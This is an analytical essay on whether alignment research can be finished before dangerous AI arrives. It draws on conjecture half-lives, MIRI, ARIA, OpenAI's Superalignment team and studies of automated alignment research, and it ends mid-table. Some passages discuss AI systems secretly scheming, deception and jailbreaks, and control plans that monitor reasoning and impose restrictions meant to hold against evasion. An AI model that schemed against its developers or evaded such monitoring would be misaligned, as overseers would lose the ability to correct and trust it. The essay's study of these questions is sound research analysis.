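Soares's view draws heavily on the history of science, but he doesn't measure how long discoveries usually take. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for forecasting AI, has tried to measure this for mathematics.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) records when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and when, if ever, they were resolved. It then estimates how long conjectures survive, including the ones still open, much as a medical study counts patients who are still alive when it ends. The results closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of these conjectures are still open after that long.

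In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had resolved 60. Their simplest model gives an open conjecture about a 1% chance of resolution each year. That implies an average wait of 100 years and a 50% chance of resolution within 69 years.

The table shows what these half-lives would mean for the plan in the worked example, with the same arrival dates and lead time.

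| Half-life of the research problem | Solved within 5 years | Solved within 10 years | Solved within 20 years | Readiness in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (original example) | 29% | 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 69 years (from Hisano and Sornette) | 5% | 10% | 18% | 6% |
| 117 years (from Bergal) | 3% | 6% | 11% | 4% |

If the missing science resembled a famous conjecture, a plan that needed it would therefore almost certainly be late.

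But the list makes conjectures look slower to solve than they usually are, because those proved quickly rarely get encyclopedia articles. Hisano and Sornette think their data badly under-represent conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades, which are the ones that matter most here. Bergal also mentions a bias in the other direction, since people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it.

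The number of mathematicians has grown enormously since 1800, so the time it took to find a proof then may be a poor guide to the time it would take today. Hisano and Sornette conclude that the data are too sparse and conditions too changeable to support a firm answer.

They did offer a best guess of 41% that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024, and nobody did. P versus NP is a famous question about which problems computers can solve quickly. The figure looks too high even on their own model. It matches the chance of an answer within 53 years of 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the question. But the model assumes that the chance of an answer each year stays the same however long the question has been open, so P versus NP, still open in 2012, had only about an 11% chance of being settled in the next twelve years. For the same reason, the years already spent on alignment don't mean that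 a solution is due.

Alignment could take more or less time to solve than a mathematical conjecture. It could take longer because researchers are still looking for the right statement of the problem, whereas a conjecture is stated exactly, so everyone knows what would count as solving it. It could take less time because a safety plan might be able to use any of several partial answers instead of having to settle one particular question.

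The historical rate may be out of date because AI systems have begun to solve open problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that an OpenAI model made ten mathematical advances announced in August, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős.

### From fission to the bomb

The atomic bomb is a natural example for anyone who thinks science can be done quickly. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, according to the US Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology* dates the first reactor to December 1942 and the first bomb test to July 1945, six years and seven months after the discovery of fission.

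How long the atomic bomb took to develop depends on the starting date. In 1934, physicists began the experiments that led to the discovery of fission, but they took four years to discover what was happening. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, attributes the delay to a series of missteps and oversights. The bomb took eleven years from the start of those experiments. Science News' *How understanding nature made the atomic bomb inevitable* (2020) suggests that the story might begin with the discovery of radioactivity in 1896, which would make the total 49 years.

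The four years before the discovery of fission may be the most relevant to a planner. The discovery was a complete surprise, so nobody in 1934 could have scheduled it. Once physicists knew about fission, money could speed up the work. The United States pursued two routes to a bomb at once, producing uranium at Oak Ridge while building reactors at Hanford to make plutonium.

This supports Soares's distinction between serial and parallel work, but it doesn't settle which kind of work alignment is. A commenter on his post objects that all his examples come from mathematics or theory, whereas engineering often speeds up in wartime because people can work on it in parallel. The reply is that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, since nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. If so, alignment research is more like nuclear physics in 1934, before fission was discovered,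 than in 1939.

People also remember the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan had small fission programmes in 1943, and none produced a bomb during the war. A fair sample would include them, although they may have failed more for lack of resources than because the physics was hard.

The physicists also had the advantage of being able to test the bomb in a desert. An alignment method may work on every system that researchers can safely test and still fail on the first one capable enough to be dangerous.

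### Einstein's eight years

Soares gives general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as one example. He thinks it would have been hard to reach without somebody withdrawing for several years to rework the basic concepts.

Einstein began working on general relativity in 1907 and published the final equations in November 1915. According to *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* (Straumann, 2011), he worked mainly on quantum problems until 1911, although he kept thinking about gravity. His concentrated work on gravity therefore took about four years.

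Einstein nearly finished much sooner. In August 1912, he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help, and Grossmann soon found that other mathematicians had already developed the tools Einstein needed. By the end of the year they were very close to the final theory. They gave up on it partly because Einstein was wrongly convinced that space had to be flat in a weak, unchanging gravitational field. Straumann estimates that errors of this kind delayed the theory by almost three years.

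So even this famous example of serial work may have been less serial than it looks, because a colleague who had spotted the mistake in 1912 might have saved Einstein much of the delay. But Janssen and Renn (2015) argue in *Arch and scaffold* that Einstein built his final equations using the framework he had developed around the mistaken version, so he may have needed some of that time.

The mathematician David Hilbert's work on Einstein's problem is a small test of how fast a brilliant newcomer could catch up. Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915 and presented his own equations that November, five days before Einstein presented the final ones. But when historians examined the page proofs of Hilbert's paper, they found that his theory was still closer in important ways to Einstein's mistaken version. Janssen and Renn conclude that Einstein needn't have worried about Hilbert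 beating him. Still, Einstein's explanation of the problem had let Hilbert get surprisingly far in under five months.

Soares picked general relativity because it illustrates deep, solitary work, and it is famous because it succeeded. Einstein's other work suggests very different timescales. He published several breakthroughs in 1905 alone, and later spent decades looking for a unified field theory that he never found. A planner who treated general relativity's eight years as typical would overlook the chance that a project succeeds quickly or never succeeds.

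### The case for faster progress

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and it prioritized policy work over research. Several people who replied thought this was too pessimistic.

One of them thinks researchers could solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years and perhaps much sooner. This person estimates that only about 10 to 20 people have tried to develop original approaches, and that many of those share similar assumptions, so the lack of success so far is only weak evidence that the problem is intractable. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light, because nearly all of them shared the same wrong idea of space and time.

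The same person argues that conceptual progress can be sudden, citing Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Outsiders see someone doing odd work on their own, and then a publication makes everything clear.

The point about numbers is strong and fits the earlier calculation about independent attempts. The examples of sudden progress are weaker, because a discovery can surprise everyone and still take a long time. Darwin had worked on his theory for about twenty years before he published his book, though it may have seemed sudden to its readers. Physicists had also spent decades on the ether before Einstein dispensed with it.

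Surprise does mean that nobody should assign a zero chance to early success just because the field looks stuck.

More researchers who can do original work would help, but training them takes time. One person who replied to MIRI suggests a long, intensive training programme, and compares it with the five or six years students spend on a bachelor's and a master's degree. Such a programme could help if AI is twenty years away, but its first class would graduate too late if AI is five years away.

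MIRI may also be wrong about how hard the problem is. A critic who has argued with the organisation since 2011 thinks it was once overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment, and is probably now overconfident in the opposite direction. The critic doubts that anyone can be so certain this far ahead, but still gives roughly even odds that humanity will lose most of its future because alignment fails, and considers that more than enough reason for a pause.

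Alignment may also require less new science than Soares supposes. A commenter on his post finds the argument persuasive if success requires a complete theory, but thinks a less rigorous "craft" of alignment might be good enough for systems up to a certain level of capability. Researchers would then need to improve the craft before developers built anything more capable, perhaps with help from the systems they had already aligned. This depends on AI improving gradually, and probably on developers agreeing to wait whenever the craft fell behind.

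The pessimists would accept less than a mathematical proof. One commenter in the same discussion says that nobody can prove by deduction that a system is aligned, and that most theoretical work doesn't aim to. Another quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who says he would accept a powerful and useful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The two sides disagree about whether a craft could meet even that standard.

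Crafts have worked without theory. Masons built cathedrals for centuries before anyone could calculate the forces in a wall. Some of their towers fell, and later masons built better ones.

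## How have research programmes changed as expected arrival dates moved closer?

Three organisations have had to decide whether to keep paying for research that might finish too late. MIRI, the British funding agency ARIA and the AI company OpenAI each began an ambitious safety programme, then dropped or redirected it within about three years. Expected arrival dates were moving closer during this time, but that seems to have had little to do with the change at OpenAI.

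### MIRI turns from research to policy

MIRI had reversed itself before. It set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that this was completely wrong, so the organisation began working on alignment.

MIRI's next big push began in 2017. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives no agreed date for AGI, because the staff didn't have one. Their combined estimate put a medium-to-high probability on nobody having built it by 2035, but they thought an earlier date more likely than they had a year or two before. One reason was that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, had gone within a few months from being unable to beat the weakest human professionals to dominating the best, without any large conceptual advance.

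The expectation of earlier AGI affected which research MIRI thought was worth doing. A project would have less time to produce useful results, and an AGI that came early was more likely to resemble the machine learning systems that already existed.

The research that Soares was most excited about nevertheless tried to avoid anything like gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting an AI system's settings. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the aim as finding new foundations for AI that people could align. That plan is demanding on a short deadline, because researchers would first have to make the discovery and developers would then have to abandon methods that were already working well for them. Even a success might have taken a long time.

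MIRI's records also give some idea of how hard it is to predict when research will be finished. For five areas of its older, public research, MIRI compared the progress it had predicted for 2015 and 2016 with the progress it thought it had made, on a scale from 1 to 5. Five of the ten predictions were exactly right, three were too high and two were too low. In one area MIRI predicted a 3 in both years and scored a 1 in both. In another it predicted a 1 and scored a 4. MIRI was forecasting its own work a single year at a time and scored the results itself, so nobody should expect to do better when predicting a discovery that may be ten years off.

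By the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the new push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

MIRI said it lost hope in the project partly because progress was too slow, given when it expected AGI to arrive. Soares's rule was that people working under a deadline should drop research that is moving too slowly and switch to something with a real chance of working. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments.

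The rule makes sense if there is a faster project to switch to, but MIRI was still looking for one. It also makes the failure harder to interpret, because a project that is hopeless with ten years left might have been on course to succeed with forty. Several people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory behind the project when they stopped.

In January 2024, MIRI announced a turn from research to policy and communications. Most of its researchers had answered a poll the previous autumn about when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, but that included one answer of 52. Nine years is little more than a third of the 25 years that Soares considers fast for the work that must be done in sequence.

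MIRI made the decision partly because of the poll and partly because its view of politics had changed. Until recently it had put much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement. Then it found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The US Senate majority leader opened a Senate forum by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other plan that it knew of.

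Soares and Yudkowsky are also pessimistic for a reason that has little to do with dates. They think humans shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. If they are right, another ten years wouldn't help today's researchers much.

Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. The announcement includes a dissenting note signed "Lisa", evidently Lisa Thiergart, the only Lisa it thanks. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought it was best at research. She wanted that research to shift towards questions regulators would need answered, such as how to write safety standards based on measurements. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

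Thiergart applied the deadline argument to policy. A legislature willing to regulate AI may still have nothing precise to put in the law until somebody does the technical work. MIRI partly adopted her view in 2024, when it started a programme on technical AI governance.

Someone replying to the announcement raised another risk, that if MIRI stakes its reputation on alignment being hard and the field then seems to make progress, people may stop listening to its other warnings, even if the progress isn't real. Someone else replied that MIRI should state what it believes anyway, and that people should trust it less if it proves wrong. That seems right, but MIRI's new plan still depends on its judgement of how hard alignment is, as the old one did.

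MIRI has since moved further in the same direction. In 2024 it still supported some alignment research (MIRI, 2024), but its appeal to donors a year later described two teams, one for communications and one for governance (MIRI, 2025). MIRI now calls for a complete stop to AI development until somebody solves alignment. Its most recent posts, from late 2026, include a memo on Chinese officials' statements about governing AI and the launch of an AI news channel.

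None of this proves that alignment research will be late. MIRI is a small organisation, and it knows most about its own approach. Its view of other approaches deserves less weight, because it was already pessimistic about most of them before its own project failed.

### ARIA stops paying for what AI companies will build anyway

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious research for the British government. Its Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027. The programme aims to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it.

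Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a power grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as a limit on how much the controller may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The AI system must supply a certificate, a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification. Finding a certificate may be extremely hard, but a small, well-understood program can check it with little computation, and the engineers don't install the controller if the check fails.

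This way, the engineers only have to define safety mathematically for the grid, not in general. But the guarantee is only as good as their model. If the model leaves out how heatwaves affect power lines, the proof won't cover heatwaves.

ARIA originally planned the programme in three parts: building the mathematical tools, developing AI systems specialised in using them, and applying both to real problems. It also hoped to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only behind such a "gatekeeper".

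The plan's main assumption about timing was that AI companies weren't about to improve AI's mathematical skill themselves. Otherwise it wouldn't have made sense to pay a dedicated team to do it.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected at the time. METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. By late 2025, he had come to think that models would soon gain many of the skills the programme needed by default, so a specialised team was much less valuable.

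Shortly before applications closed for the next stage of the machine learning work, Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably choose none of the teams. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection immediately. Dalrymple said he hadn't realised this was possible, and he and the agency's chief executive quickly agreed.

Nora Ammann has since become the programme's director. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 update on the programme's aims, she explains that ARIA cancelled the whole machine learning part and moved its £18m to the mathematical tools, so that they could do more and be ready sooner.

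Moving money into theory can make sense as timelines shorten, because if AI companies are going to supply the mathematical skill for free, the tools are the part still missing. Some of the work is very ambitious, and Ammann compares it to the 1970 model that became the foundation for modern databases. Faster AI progress brings forward the date by which the plan must be ready, but it also removes some of the work. Completion time therefore depends on arrival date, as in the earlier model, although this helps only because companies want to sell the mathematical skill that the plan needs.

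ARIA also changed what it would use the tools for. Dalrymple wanted to start with computer security, partly because the programme needed to make a difference sooner and researchers learn much faster from software than from physical systems. The first demonstration might be a firewall, a program that controls what traffic may enter a network, with a proof that it works. In an American military research programme about a decade ago, software with proofs of this kind withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Writing such proofs by hand takes too much effort for large systems, so ARIA hopes AI can do most of it.

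Ammann's second reason for the new direction is political. She thinks an international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The programme now aims to achieve much less. A verified firewall could stop an AI system from breaking into a power station over the internet, but not from persuading an employee to let it in, and it would not make the system better aligned. The original plan might have restrained dangerous AI directly, but it required many governments to agree on how to deploy AI.

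ARIA's programme still faces a deadline, because it ends in 2027 and Ammann expects the most important uses of its tools to come after that, from other people. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher that same year. Ammann also leaves open whether the programme should assume that leading models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The checking program doesn't require the AI to be trustworthy, but people will still depend on AI to help write the models and specifications.

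ARIA stopped the machine learning work before choosing anyone to do its next stage, so the cancellation is not evidence of whether that work would have succeeded.

### OpenAI's four-year team lasts ten months

The Superalignment team had the most explicit deadline of the three. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive "this decade". If it came at the end of 2029, a solution in July 2027 would leave about two and a half years to apply it.

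OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale. The team would check its techniques partly by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the techniques detected them. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, over the four years. It admitted that success wasn't guaranteed, and set itself the high standard of also convincing other experts that the problem was solved.

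OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into its planned four years, in the same week that its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people who knew the team's work and said that it never received anything close to the promised share, and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant almost nothing until the fourth year, in which case OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it closed the team.

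Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some had evidently left the company or were worried about their jobs, so they may have had grievances. OpenAI didn't reply to his questions. But Leike complained publicly about the same shortage, and five of the sources supported his account.

The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power started. Most said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its computing power. One source said the shortage had been there from the start.

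OpenAI described the change as a reorganisation and told reporters it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, and the companies argued that safety work shouldn't happen in a silo. Critics replied that a separate team is the best way to make sure the work gets resources. But OpenAI's team had been separate and still hadn't got the resources, so a separate team isn't enough without someone powerful to defend it.

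An opinion article in Lawfare drew a stronger conclusion, arguing that people who think alignment is the most important problem would leave one of the best places to work on it only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment. This argument is more convincing for Leike, who gave that sort of reason himself, than for Sutskever, who had tried to remove his boss. The article also rightly found it implausible that OpenAI had closed the team because it had already solved the problem.

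The episode is therefore strong evidence about commitment but almost none about scientific difficulty. The team published one study, on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of computing power blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI stopped the work early, so nobody knows how far the team would have got in four years with the promised resources, and the episode doesn't show that alignment can't be solved by a deadline.

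Restarting the team would not have been easy either. By August 2024, Fortune had listed eight more people who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman.

### Planning to be ready at any time

After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described their approach to safety work from then on. Kahn summarises it as putting much more emphasis on testing the models under development than on theories about how to make future models safe.

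Google DeepMind reached a similar position by reasoning about dates, and it calls its preference for quickly usable measures "anytime". In computer science, an anytime algorithm gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped and a better one if it runs longer. Developers who follow an anytime safety plan likewise start with measures they can use quickly and keep improving them for as long as they have time.

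In the earlier model's terms, completion time hardly matters, because some version of the measures is always complete. But a company that judges measures by how easily they fit today's systems will tend to pass over any that need a different kind of system.

In January 2025, a member of Apollo Research set out a short-timeline plan for a scenario in which a company expects to build AGI by 2027 and refuses to delay by more than three months. The plan assumes no major breakthrough in alignment, so it has to work with roughly the tools that already exist.

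The plan aims to reach the first AI systems that can greatly speed up alignment research without any of them being stolen or secretly working against its developers. It doesn't try to align a superintelligence. The top priorities are to keep AI systems reasoning in language that people can read, to monitor that reasoning and the systems' actions, and to put restrictions in place that would hold even if a system tried to get around them. The plan also calls for more research on deception, better tests and tighter security.

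The author doubts that any company could adopt all the recommended security measures within two or three years, so it would have to choose among them. Some take years to develop and will exist in 2027 only if work on them starts before they seem necessary.

The plan's advantage is that none of its main parts needs a scientific discovery. But its first line of defence depends on readable reasoning, which is partly a lucky feature of how current systems work. Developers may find that systems do better when their reasoning is unreadable, and the plan would then lose that defence.

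One reader also objected that it leaves governments out. The author assumed governments wouldn't react in time, and so had no reason to include work that might make them react. If enough people plan on that assumption, they will help make it true. MIRI also thought time was short, but it chose the opposite course because it didn't expect the available tools to be enough.

A short deadline rules out slow research, but the choice among the quick options still depends on how hard one thinks alignment is and how much one expects from governments.

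### Which changes did the dates cause?

A simple test is whether an organisation would have made the same change if it had still thought AGI was forty years away.

ARIA almost certainly wouldn't have cancelled its machine learning work if expected arrival dates had not moved closer. Dalrymple gave faster progress as the reason, nobody reported a failed result, and the £18m stayed within the programme. It is less clear that shorter timelines caused the change of aim, because Ammann's doubts about an international consensus are partly about politics. Timelines may still have mattered, since a consensus that came too late for dangerous AI in 2030 might be in time for 2060.

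In MIRI's case, the influence of expected dates is hard to separate from that of research results, because calling research "too slow" means judging its results against a date. If MIRI had expected to have forty years left, it might still have given up on the 2017 project, since Soares suspected that the theory could be wrong. But it would have had more reason to try to fix the theory and much less reason to leave research for policy. One person who replied to the 2024 announcement similarly wrote that they would be far less keen on government intervention without the premise that alignment will be late.

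Money doesn't explain MIRI's change in strategy. It began scaling back its research around the end of 2020, its highest-spending year between 2019 and 2023, when it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone. By late 2024 it had about $16 million in reserve, enough for two years, and hadn't held a fundraiser since 2019. If anything, the new strategy was a financial risk, because MIRI didn't know whether donors who had funded alignment research would also fund policy work.

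MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in about $3.4 million, 56% of its target, and that further donations helped roughly triple the reserves. This money may help keep MIRI on its present course, but it can't have caused a decision made two years earlier. The departures in 2020 don't explain the change either, since people left because MIRI was moving away from the work they were suited to.

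At OpenAI, by contrast, the expected date was a reason to create the Superalignment team, and an earlier date would have been a reason to give it more computing power. The team lacked resources and eventually lost its leaders. Altman and Brockman didn't defend the change of course by saying that AGI was coming sooner, though one could argue that testing current models is the better response to a short deadline and that OpenAI was right to change.

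Three cases are too few to show how common each cause is. They are also not a random sample, because organisations usually have to explain a change of course but have nothing to announce when they continue a slow programme.

The earlier calculation of readiness assumed that the research would continue until it succeeded or the deadline passed, but all three of these programmes stopped or changed much sooner. If the research plan in the worked example has a 10% chance each year of permanently losing its funding, its leaders or its sponsor's interest, the plan's chance of being ready falls from 33% to 21%.

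Most of that loss comes from the later arrival dates. If dangerous AI arrives in five years, the chance of finishing in time drops from 19% to 16%. If it arrives in 20 years, the chance drops from 71% to 38%, because the programme has to survive for up to 18 years before it can use the extra time.

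## Can AI systems do the missing research in time?

A plan that needs twenty years of research also needs twenty years of funding. This is one reason many people in AI safety hope AI will do most of the research, and much faster.

The hope that AI systems can do the missing research in time depends on whether they become good at alignment research before they become dangerous. If they do, developers could run thousands of copies day and night on the unsolved problems and have the answers before building anything more capable.

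*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems might take over alignment research, then argues that this could fail. Developers would build AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and confirm that the agents are not *scheming* (secretly pursuing their own goals). The agents would write code, run experiments and look for faults in a slightly more capable successor. If the evidence showed that the successor was safe, it would help align the next system. People would hand over more of the work with each generation, until the agents were better than people at all of it.

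People would then only have to build a trustworthy AI that does research about as well as they do, instead of aligning a superintelligence by themselves. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever and now leads alignment research at Anthropic, calls building such an AI a "much easier" challenge.

In the short-timeline plan by a member of Apollo Research, the first such AI might compress 100 years of human safety research into less than one. Transformer's figures imply that about 600 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. A field of that size does 100 person-years of work in two months, so the 100 years can't be one person's work. A century of work by the whole field would be 60,000 person-years.

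The work also has to fit into the time available. Suppose that the remaining research would take R years at today's pace, that AI makes it s times as fast, and that the lead time is again L. Let W be the window between the arrival of AI that can provide this speed-up and the arrival of dangerous AI. The proposal works only if

R/s + L < W

If the missing research would take 100 years and AI systems sped it up a hundredfold, it would still take one year. With a lead time of three months, the window has to be longer than fifteen months, and nobody knows whether it will be.

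### Research with a score to improve

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper covers ten faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). Five automated researchers, all run by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours.

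Each AI researcher read earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests. The AI researchers could see one another's results and build on them.

A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect one. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve on every test. With two tests, a method that closed 40% of one gap and 10% of the other would score 20%, but a method that closed 80% of one and none of the other would score zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

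The AI researchers reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in the sycophancy runs that Chen and colleagues used to test which parts of their system mattered, the complete system closed only 23 to 29% of the gap.

They also compared the AI researchers with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

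This comparison favors the AI researchers much more than it seems to. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI researchers scored roughly 150 methods for each fault and learned from them. The scores also depend partly on luck, so the best of 150 methods will look better than it is. For three of the seven faults, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model, so the AI researchers had little to beat. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. A fairer one would give the people 48 hours to test and revise their ideas.

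It is still good evidence that AI can try many ideas cheaply. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, and the people were paid $150.

Such methods may not work on the models that companies release. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine copies of Claude looked for ways a weak model could teach a stronger one. On a scale where 1 means the strong model reaches its full ability, they scored 0.97, while two human researchers scored 0.23. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

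Chen and colleagues got further by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit for the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is close to what the proposal needs, since a weaker system improved a stronger one. But the difference in capability was small, and the score doesn't cover faults outside the ten.

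Anthropic announced the study as *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The paper's current title is less bold. It drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fairly describes what the study tested.

### Research without one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on questions that have no score. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

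An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional money for processors, and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions. They rejected both, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

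The agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of that kind could work. AI reviewers repeatedly said the drafts weren't good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

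Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and most of the same problems appeared. Unlike the original agent, this one spent its entire budget too quickly, in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They had also worked on the question for months, while the agents had six days. Several of the people who ran the study say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. These limitations don't make the rejections look wrong, because the graders' complaints were about basic reasoning. But the study tested only models from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones.

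David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who graded the persona paper, has also forecast what people will be able to delegate to AI. In his moderate case, by the middle of 2027 AI could do open-ended experimental work that takes about a week, but not a full cycle of research. Researchers are managing mostly AIs by then only in his aggressive case.

OpenAI's own figures also show AI doing much of the work under close supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

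The time AI agents spend running is a poor measure of progress, because people may have to spend hours correcting their work. Over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but warns that alignment may not keep pace.

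### Why the hard-to-check work matters most

A test for deception is useful only if somebody has worked out what deception looks like and how to provoke it. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) classes this as conceptual research, which works out what to aim for and how to measure it. Empirical research then runs experiments towards that aim, and direct alignment work makes a particular system safer, for example by checking its training data.

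Chen and colleagues automated empirical and direct work after people had done the conceptual part by building the tests. But the basic science that alignment lacks is mostly conceptual. No existing test would let an AI system check whether it has found a correct theory of how goals form or a reliable way to read a model's reasoning.

Any research that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole can go. Suppose that AI does 99 of the 100 years of research a hundred times as fast, but can't speed up the last year, which is conceptual work. The 99 years take about one year, so the total is almost two. If ten of the hundred years are conceptual work like this, the total is nearly eleven years, which is only about nine times as fast overall.

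Cotton-Barratt thinks that anyone who could automate conceptual research well would be nearly done, because the AI could then plan the other work and judge whether it had succeeded. Automating only the other work could still keep systems safe enough to avoid a catastrophe while the conceptual research continues.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments or formal proofs, and hopes to use a huge amount of it to help automate conceptual research safely. For example, AI could run thousands of experiments to find which ways of checking an argument catch the most mistakes. With formal proofs, the conceptual work is deciding which theorem would make an AI system safe.

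One reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* replied that ordinary science relies on concepts more than Carlsmith allows. The reader had looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed after release and found very different numbers. More measurements don't help much until somebody works out what each number measures.

The persona and table studies offer a little hope. When asked to judge as strict referees, the AI reviewers never accepted the agents' drafts, and they found many of the same faults as the human graders. If AI can recognise bad conceptual work, developers could use its verdicts to train AI to do better. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts.

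### If capabilities speed up too

An AI system that can design and run alignment experiments can also design and run experiments that make AI more capable, so automating research also brings dangerous AI sooner. Cotton-Barratt thinks the skills overlap so heavily that safety researchers needn't try to speed up this automation, because it will come anyway.

The table shows two invented plans under the assumptions that the arrival date depends only on research and that AI makes both alignment and capabilities research ten times as fast.

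| Plan | Alignment research left | Lead time | Dangerous AI arrives in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long plan, today's pace | 12 years | none | 10 years | 2 years late |
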